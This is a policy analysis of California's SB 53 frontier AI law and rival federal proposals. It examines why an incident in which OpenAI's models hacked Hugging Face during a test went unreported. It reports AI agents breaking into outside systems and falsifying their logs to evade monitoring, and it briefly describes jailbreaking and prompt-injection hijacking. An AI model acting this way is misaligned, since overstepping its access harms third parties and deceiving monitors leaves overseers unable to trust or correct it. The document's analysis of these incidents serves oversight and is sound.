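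Under SB 53, a developer must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He could have meant that the incident wasn't serious enough, or that the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Was the incident too minor, or were the models too small?

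The law requires a report only if the incident concerns one of the developer's frontier models and fits one of four descriptions. The table shows how the California Legislature's text applies to what is publicly known.

| Type of incident | Further conditions | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
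| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results; the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Not in a test designed to elicit this, and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

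OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but the law counts a loss of control only if it hurts someone.

The deception rule is harder to apply. Agents that falsify their logs are arguably deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The state could also argue that the models had shown an increased catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI could reply that the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and that stealing test answers falls far short of that.

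Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. But a spokesperson for his office later made an argument based on the kind of incident, not on compute, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish prefers the other explanation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so he must have been relying on someone else's account of OpenAI's models, perhaps the state's. He could still be right, because if all the models involved were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had no duty to report them, however deceptive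 they were. Outsiders can't check, because AI companies usually keep secret how much compute they use for training.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so his claim probably requires that at least one of the models exceeded it. If one did, compute can't be why SB 53 missed the incident, and McCandlish is wrong.

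At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, her claim conflicts with outside analysts' estimates, reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that a few models had already crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

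In September Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to the state's AI rules, including broader incident reporting, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Alarm over the incidents prompted the order, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This supports the view that the definition of an incident is too narrow. The report also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, so the state evidently thinks its law covers too few developers as well.

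Judging by the statute's text, the definition of an incident explains the lack of a clear duty to report better than the compute threshold does. Three of the four descriptions would have excluded the hack regardless of the models' size, so compute could have been decisive only under the fourth. If California had lowered its threshold to 10^25 before the summer and changed nothing else, OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to report. If the state had instead removed the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the rule on loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report the incident as long as one of the models was above 10^26.

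Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident shortly before they passed the bill. They limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm, an amendment that the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the concessions to opponents.

### Similar incidents at other large companies

KQED warned in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose. By the end of September, Anthropic had said that its models hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta had said that one of its models hacked another company. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had entered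 a government health statistics portal in June.

All four developers are rich and famous, so officials could easily have noticed them without a legal category. These incidents are therefore weak evidence that the "frontier" label draws attention to the wrong companies, although small developers may have had undiscovered incidents. In Britain, by contrast, most of the energy suppliers that failed were outside the Big Six.

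The compute threshold may matter more for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the models that hacked the three organisations were also below that threshold, SB 53 would not have required a report even if someone had died.

### Models used only inside a company

One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, and much of SB 53 applies only when a developer releases a model. A developer must publish its report when it "deploys" a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outside specialists access mainly to test the model does not count. When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, it also postponed any duty to publish a report on that model, so the public would learn less about it than about the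 models OpenAI considered safe enough to release.

The category covers internal models because it applies from the start of training. The duty to report critical safety incidents also applies before release. The reporting form must include a question about whether internal use was involved, which shows that legislators expected incidents inside companies. A large frontier developer's safety framework must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

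The weakness is that the state receives periodic summaries written by the developers themselves. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If a company sent summaries on 1 June and 1 September, the whole period that METR and Redwood examined, from 26 June to 13 July, would fall between them. The summaries also give officials the company's view of the risk without the test results or logs behind it.

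The public sees none of this because, according to the committee's analysis, legislators removed internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of an unreleased model's hacking skills could help an attacker, but officials could have received fuller reports without publishing them. For internal models, then, the failure was in the duties rather than the category, except for models below 10^26 operations, which the category didn't cover.

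### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. DeepSeek released two in the winter of 2024–25 that attracted worldwide attention, V3 and R1. DeepSeek reported that V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 per cent of the compute set as California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Erben and colleagues estimate that the later training that turned V3 into R1 brought the total to about 4.1 × 10^24 operations.

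The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models either, even though an American government testing centre had found them far easier to jailbreak and hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to break its safety rules through prompts. An attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Neither weakness depends on the model's size, and a less capable model may be easier to misuse than a more capable one.

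By 2026 such models were harder to dismiss as second-rate. In May Sexton listed DeepSeek among seven frontier models. In September Wiener told Mission Local that countless open models were already available to download, many from overseas, and that nobody fully understood their risks.

The first reason the category failed here is that a developer can build a capable model with far less compute than California's threshold. Lowering the threshold would still leave a problem of jurisdiction. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, wherever that person is, so the law could in principle cover DeepSeek. But it would be hard to collect a penalty from a company in China, and a court could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

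The duties would not have helped much either. A smaller frontier developer can leave safety test results out of its release report. The government centre learned about DeepSeek's weaknesses by testing its models. Regulators can do this with any open-weight model, whether or not a law covers its developer, so in this respect, open-weight models are easier to oversee than an unreleased model at OpenAI.

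### Biological models

Some AI models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released with its partners in 2025. It analyses DNA sequences and writes new ones. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA bases, which took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula.

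SB 53 does not cover Evo 2, because the model's training compute is about a forty-fifth of the law's threshold. The law also applies only to "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Evo 2's training data come from all branches of life, but it outputs DNA, so it probably doesn't meet that definition. Even if California lowered the compute threshold to 10^24, the law would probably still not cover Evo 2.

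The executive order's biological threshold would have covered Evo 2, which used about 22 times that much compute. California did not adopt that threshold, even though SB 53 lists expert-level help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks it addresses. The law could cover a chatbot that gave such help but would not cover a specialised model that designed the dangerous part of the weapon.

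There is less evidence of danger here than in the Hugging Face case. Evo 2 has no known connection with any attack, and its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skills that a DNA model doesn't provide. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that proposed known chemical weapons agents, is better evidence that a small specialised model can be dangerous, but nobody made the molecules. Given this evidence, a duty to notify the state about such models would be easier to justify than the full set of frontier duties.

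### A narrow law by choice

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a law hasn't failed just because it leaves out things it was never meant to cover. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies, and left models behind the frontier for a possible later law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this restraint, arguing that the state should collect information before writing stricter rules because nobody yet agrees on how to test for dangerous behaviour. David Sacks made a similar argument against a threshold of 10^25, saying it could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes.

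One reasonable defence of the compute and revenue thresholds is that a university laboratory with a DNA model or a start-up with a modest chatbot may have nobody to write a safety framework. But even Reason Foundation, which assumes much slower gains in training efficiency than Ho and colleagues estimated, warns that a fixed compute threshold will become outdated.

Sacks's objection is also weaker in California because the state has a revenue test. If California lowered its compute threshold but kept its $500 million revenue threshold, smaller developers would have only the basic duties.

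The definition of a critical safety incident mainly spares companies that have incidents, and this summer those were some of the richest in the industry. The wish to spare small companies doesn't explain the definition, because a small developer whose models never escape has nothing to report under a broad definition or a narrow one. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law, which fits the committee's list of concessions. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

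The law could require reports of any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems without requiring a report of every odd thing a model does in a test. That would address the better argument for a narrow definition, which is that an office receiving all those reports might overlook the important ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy and urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 served that purpose badly when it left the state to learn about Hugging Face from company announcements.

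Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. But the Department of Technology's yearly review, which starts in 2027, must cover only how the law defines the models and developers it applies to, and can leave out the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must also begin publishing yearly summaries of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition, the first summary need not mention Hugging Face.

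## Who gains from the frontier label, and where does scrutiny go?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, are on most lists of frontier developers. If the same few companies fill these lists every year, "frontier developer" may have come to mean a fixed group that gets most of the scrutiny. These companies may also benefit from the label. Critics suspect that large developers support safety laws partly because the laws would cost their rivals more.

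### The same five companies

The table compares the founders of the Frontier Model Forum with three later lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve companies that had published a policy for handling severe risks from their models. Sexton counted the makers of frontier models in May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power of the five largest frontier developers.

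| Company | Founded the Forum, July 2023 | Had a safety policy, December 2025 | Had a frontier model, May 2026 | Among the five largest, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No | No | Yes | No |

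Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on all four lists. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) did not found the Forum but are on the other three. These five are the only companies that had both a published safety policy and a frontier model. A fuller comparison would add the companies that signed the EU's code of practice or published frameworks under SB 53, since those lists depend more on law than on reputation.

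The membership has changed, though. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and by 2026 it was among the five largest. Microsoft helped found the Forum but is on neither of the 2026 lists. The group with safety policies has grown too. METR's first report, in August 2024, covered three policies, and its December 2025 report covered twelve, including those of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such a policy, and four more joined later, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one by December 2025.

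METR also checked the policies for nine elements, such as conditions for halting development. The policies of G42, Microsoft and four of the five largest developers have all nine. The policy of the fifth, xAI, has six, while that of Magic, a much smaller company, has seven. METR checked only whether each element was present, and a company may ignore its own policy, but a small company can evidently write one as complete as those of the largest developers.

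DeepSeek and Mistral had frontier models by Sexton's count but are on none of the other lists. The Arc Institute, which developed the DNA model Evo 2, is on none of the four lists.

Spending on computing explains the group of five better than the frontier label does. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion. It estimates that Anthropic's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 209,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to over a million a year later. A newcomer would need billions of dollars a year to keep up, regardless of its legal designation. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it has no definition separating "frontier" uses of computing from others, such as generating images, so its list depends partly on convention.

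### Does outside testing follow the label?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, but the same month OpenAI proposed a compulsory version in which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to keep pace with every release.

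A rule like this could draw testing towards labelled companies by using up the testers' time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI can do 30 evaluations a year and that five large developers each release five covered models in that time. Evaluating those 25 models once each would leave time for five evaluations of everything else, including specialised models like Evo 2 and open-weight models from abroad. Lowering the compute threshold without hiring more testers would leave even less time for these.

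So far, officials have looked beyond the best-known companies. CAISI tested DeepSeek, which is not among the twelve with a safety policy, and the EU's AI Office has questioned far more providers than the five largest. It is harder to judge whether the press looks as widely. Google confirmed Gemini's hacks when The Wall Street Journal asked, but nobody can tell whether a reporter would have thought to ask an obscure company. Officials can also easily overlook the rest of a market, as British officials did when they modelled mainly the Big Six energy suppliers.

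Counting tests and articles would not settle the question, because the famous companies also have the most users and often the best models. A researcher would have to compare a company that joins a list with a similar one that doesn't:

effect of the label = change for the company that joined − change for the company that did not

Suppose outside groups test two companies four times each in one year, and then one of the companies joins a list. The next year, they test the listed company ten times and the other seven times. Testing rose by six for the listed company and by three for the other, so the label would account for three extra tests. New York's registration system could make this comparison possible from 2027 if the state publishes the names of registered companies. Without such a comparison, there are only anecdotes for and against the idea that scrutiny follows the label.

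### The fight over Anthropic's 10^25 line

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its largest companies, bends regulation to its own benefit. The clearest recent accusation of regulatory capture in AI concerns Anthropic. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed safety duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimated that these criteria would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, the five companies on Epoch AI's list.

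In October someone leaked a draft federal bill with the same compute threshold. The draft never mentions Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that it was a translation of the framework's ideas for a few congressional offices (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

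David Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, attacked the draft on 17 October. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily and might gain an advantage over smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes.

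This would be true of any fixed cost. If the duties cost every covered company $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic, which reportedly had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025, would have spent about 0.4 per cent. Anthropic would gain overall if it made more than $20 million in profit from business taken from weakened rivals.

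Revenue and spending tests weaken this argument, because a large company can't use the law to burden a rival that the law exempts. Under the June framework, a start-up that earned $100 million and spent $300 million on research would have no obligations, however much compute it used. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, an earlier proposal, also exempted start-ups. The $500 million figure in the June framework would rise with inflation, unlike the £1 billion threshold for British grocers. The companies most at risk would be those just above $500 million, because they could take customers from the leaders but would still be small enough for the cost of compliance to hurt them.

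Anthropic's Sam McCandlish responded to the accusation by saying that a lower threshold "would likely hit us harder than most". A threshold of 10^25 would bring many of the company's 2026 models into scope for the first time. He is probably right about the number of models. But Anthropic already publishes a safety policy with all nine of METR's elements, and a company that had never written one would have more new work to do, even for a single model.

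### Who would the draft cover?

The draft treats small companies differently than the June framework does. Rijo reports that the draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, but that anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^25 operations counts as a "frontier developer", regardless of revenue. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

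Developer C, the invented company with $80 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations, would be a frontier developer under the draft. It would have no obligations under the June framework unless its research budget exceeded $1 billion a year. D, the company with the hacking model, would remain outside both because it used fewer than 10^25 operations.

Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against the draft than against the framework. How much stronger depends on what the lower tier has to do. According to Rijo's summary, the heavier duties, such as paying outside experts to check models, fall on the biggest laboratories. If companies like C only had to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, as in California, the cost would be small compared with that of their training runs. They would find it much harder to afford an outside evaluation every 180 days.

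"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for the next few years at least. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies only about 60 developers above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, while Silicon Valley has thousands of start-ups. But Sacks has a better case over ten years than over two, because many of those 60 developers would be far from the frontier and the number would keep growing if Congress left the threshold alone.

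The FRONTIER Act, the rival bill in Congress, has a higher compute threshold and three tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, every developer above 10^26 operations would have to file basic reports, and heavier duties would depend on revenue and AI development spending. The top tier's thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years, which about five companies would meet. The post praises the use of spending because an earlier draft, based only on revenue, would have let a laboratory with rich investors and no sales train frontier models without any obligations.

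The Anthropic draft could also favour large companies by replacing state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The largest developers would then have one federal set of duties instead of several state sets. A developer whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under California's or New York's law, so the draft would mostly add to its work.

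### The opposite complaint

Safety advocates objected that the draft asked too little of companies like Anthropic. Hashim wrote that it would let outside evaluators certify themselves, without a licence. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could initially suspend the model for 45 days. The court would have to consider the harm its order would do to the developer, the users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

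*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it soon promised changes. Cimino said the new version would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. Mowshowitz replied that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. They disagree about whether it is worse to stop a safe model for some weeks or to leave a dangerous one running during a court case.

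Anthropic's June framework also kept part of the wording that left OpenAI without a clear duty to report the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic proposed that companies report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, which goes further than California's law, but a loss of control would still count only if it caused death or bodily injury. Anthropic published the framework a month before the hack showed the problem with this definition. A law that used it could cover ten times as many models as California's and still miss the same kind of incident.

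Sacks and the safety advocates accuse Anthropic of opposite things, but both could be partly right. A large company that already writes safety reports might like a law that requires everyone else to write them and makes it hard for officials to go further. The draft is consistent with this motive, but also with Cimino's explanation that some members of Congress won't pass a safety law unless it limits the states.

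### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

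OpenAI said that its new safeguards had taken a lot of engineering work and computing power and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that competitors might find such demands harder to meet. The request could also help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it takes safety seriously after an embarrassing summer.

The effect on competitors would depend on which tier California put the new duties in. If the duties applied only to large frontier developers, rivals such as Google and Meta would have to pay to comply, and start-ups would be exempt. OpenAI would still benefit, because it has already paid for its safeguards and would no longer be the only one slowed down. If the duties applied to every frontier developer, Kimura's worry would be much more serious.

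A company can have a selfish reason to ask for a good rule. If monitoring during training would have caught the attack on Hugging Face earlier, the case for requiring it is the same whether OpenAI or its critics propose it. How much a rule burdens small companies is a better test of regulatory capture than who asked for it.

The largest developers also don't lobby as a bloc. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with other large companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Five companies that disagree about a bill's main requirement will struggle to capture a regulator together, though each may still win concessions for itself.

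### Standing, access and costs

The best-documented benefit of being a leading developer is access to the people who write the rules. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's framework written as a bill. Trump's June order calls for developers to help choose the "trusted partners" that will see covered models early. A software company that sees a strong hacking model a month before release has time to fix its own products, so developers have some say over who gets that protection.

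Whether the label gives them this access is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth consulting without it, because they have money and know things about their models that officials don't. G42 offers a rough check. By METR's count, its safety policy is as complete as theirs, but it is not one of the five largest developers. If G42 had similar influence in Washington, a reputation for safety would seem to matter in its own right. If it had much less, size and expertise would be the more likely explanation, although a foreign company might have less influence anyway.

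Investors don't seem to require a developer to belong to the recognized frontier group. DeepSeek had no safety policy on METR's list in December 2025, yet Cravath reports that it raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of over $50 billion. This is only weak evidence against Zuckerman's idea that outsiders undervalue companies that don't fit the usual categories, because DeepSeek was already famous for its models. An unknown developer might find it harder to raise money. Official designation appears to have had some value for bank shareholders, but there is no similar estimate for AI developers.

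The costs are the least certain part. OpenAI called its own costs great, but it was asking for credit for its safeguards and so had a reason to stress the expense. The $20 million in the earlier example is hypothetical, and much of the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic depends on the real figure. For a company with $500 million in revenue, duties costing $1 million a year would be a negligible expense, but duties costing $50 million would take a tenth of its revenue, and Sacks would be right to worry about companies just above the threshold. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, should at least show what one of the more expensive duties costs.

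## What other tests could decide who is overseen, and how could they be kept current?

The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic was mostly about where to set a compute threshold. A legislature could instead select developers by what they spend, what their models can do or how many people use them, and apply some duties to all developers. Any of these tests could go out of date, so it matters who can change them and how quickly.

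*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible tests into four kinds: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of building a model, including compute; properties of the model; and its impact, such as its number of users. Lawmakers should start from the law's purpose. For example, they can exempt small businesses to protect start-ups, or test models for a dangerous skill to prevent its misuse. They should also consider how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

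Outside checks matter because companies may wrongly decide that a law doesn't cover them. The report cites an earlier New York law on AI that left this decision to the companies. If a company published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was exempt or breaking the law.

### Research spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes selecting companies for oversight instead of models. Its sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so the law would not cover a bank that spent $2 billion on fraud detection.

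They think AI companies are more like banks than drug companies. Once a company has shipped a batch of pills, what it does later rarely makes them more dangerous, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. But a failure in a bank's controls can make a safe product risky overnight. Some AI dangers also come from how a company operates. An employee might sabotage its safety systems, or a foreign government might steal an unpublished training method. Two models can also be dangerous together if one is a highly capable agent and the other is weaker but can provide secret information about biological weapons. Testing each model separately could miss this danger.

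Selecting companies also avoids some problems with compute thresholds. With a threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all later computing counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. A covered model might also invent a method that lets its developer train an equally good model below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle these issues, but two states might settle them differently, and the same model could then be covered by one state's law but not the other's.

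A company-level law can require disclosures at fixed intervals instead of at each release. Fixed intervals would have mattered when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, because under SB 53 the delay also postponed any public report on the model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is sceptical of generic developer-level thresholds because they could miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and include a huge company from another industry that was only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI research largely solves the second problem, but could still miss a developer that spends little. DeepSeek may not stay below a spending threshold for long, since its first funding round raised enough to pay for more than $1 billion of research a year for several years.

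A developer might try to evade the test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Disputes are more likely over what counts as research, since a company whose engineers improve a released chatbot could record their salaries as customer support.

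Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But budgets are growing quickly. A developer that spends $200 million and triples its budget every year would pass $1 billion in about a year and a half. They concede that their test would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for regulating those companies.

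### Combining criteria

A law that uses two tests can cover developers that meet both or those that meet at least one. California's top tier requires both high compute and high revenue. As an invented example, suppose each of two tests misses 20 per cent of dangerous developers and covers 30 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
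|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 30% |
| Must meet both tests | 36% | 9% |
| Must meet at least one | 4% | 51% |

The real differences would probably be smaller, because rich companies tend to use the most compute and the tests would often misclassify the same developers. Still, it makes sense to impose expensive duties such as audits only on developers that meet both tests, and cheap duties such as notification on those that meet either, since requiring a harmless developer to notify does little damage.

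Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed design, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring a company's other activities into scope. If Anthropic had trained one such model, its smaller Claude models would also be in scope. But a newcomer with no model above the threshold would still have no duties.

Extra criteria also give developers more to measure and dispute, and states may drop them to match one another's laws. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments replaced that provision with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

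### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

A relative threshold might cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, the figure Sacks gave for leading models, the threshold would be 10^26. If a developer then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. This would keep the list of covered models fairly short without amendments to the law.

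If the threshold rises with the largest training run, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could leave the category when a larger run takes place, although nothing about the model has changed. A company could therefore free its rivals and its own older models from oversight by training a much larger model. Developers also couldn't plan ahead, because the threshold would depend on their rivals' training runs, which are usually secret. A regulator could fix the planning problem by publishing a threshold each January based on the previous year's largest run, but it would need reliable reports from developers.

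A relative compute threshold would also miss leading models that didn't need much compute, such as some of Anthropic's in 2026. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities avoids this by comparing what models can do instead of how much compute they used, but regulators then need a way to measure capability.

### Testing for the dangerous skill

Some safety laws measure the danger directly. For example, American law limits the lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and laboratories test for it. An AI law could similarly cover any model that breaks into a standard test network in more than half its attempts. It would cover Developer D's hacking model despite its low compute, but not a large model that couldn't hack.

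AI researchers don't agree on how to measure hacking or deception the way chemists agree on how to measure lead. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous skills, because a company that tested its model thoroughly might take on new duties it could have avoided by not checking. Less testing would be especially damaging now, since much of what the public knows about these risks comes from developers.

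Timing is another problem, because a dangerous skill may appear during training, when it is hardest to measure.

If the law made testing compulsory, developers couldn't avoid duties by not testing their models, but regulators would still have to decide which models to test. CAISI can test any open-weight model without its developer's help, but it needs access to test a closed one. Regulators could use a compute threshold to choose which closed models to test, much as Heim and Koessler proposed.

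The number of users is easier to measure. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a model's user count is available only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know it. A threshold based on users would also have missed the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Pretraining loss

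OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed another measure on 22 November. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text before later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability p that it gave to the correct one:

loss = −average of ln(p)

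Loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is lower when a model predicts better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.4 would have a loss of about 0.92. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69.

Pachocki expects important new capabilities to appear as OpenAI's models reach losses of about 0.70 to 0.68. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His proposal concerns the pace of development, but a legislature could also use loss to decide which developers to oversee.

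The best argument for a loss threshold is that loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or better pretraining methods, so a model can't stay outside the threshold merely because its developer found a way to pretrain it with less compute. But loss can fall very quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the earlier rate but about seven weeks at the recent one, which would leave officials little time to set a new limit.

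Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December but described three drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.903) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

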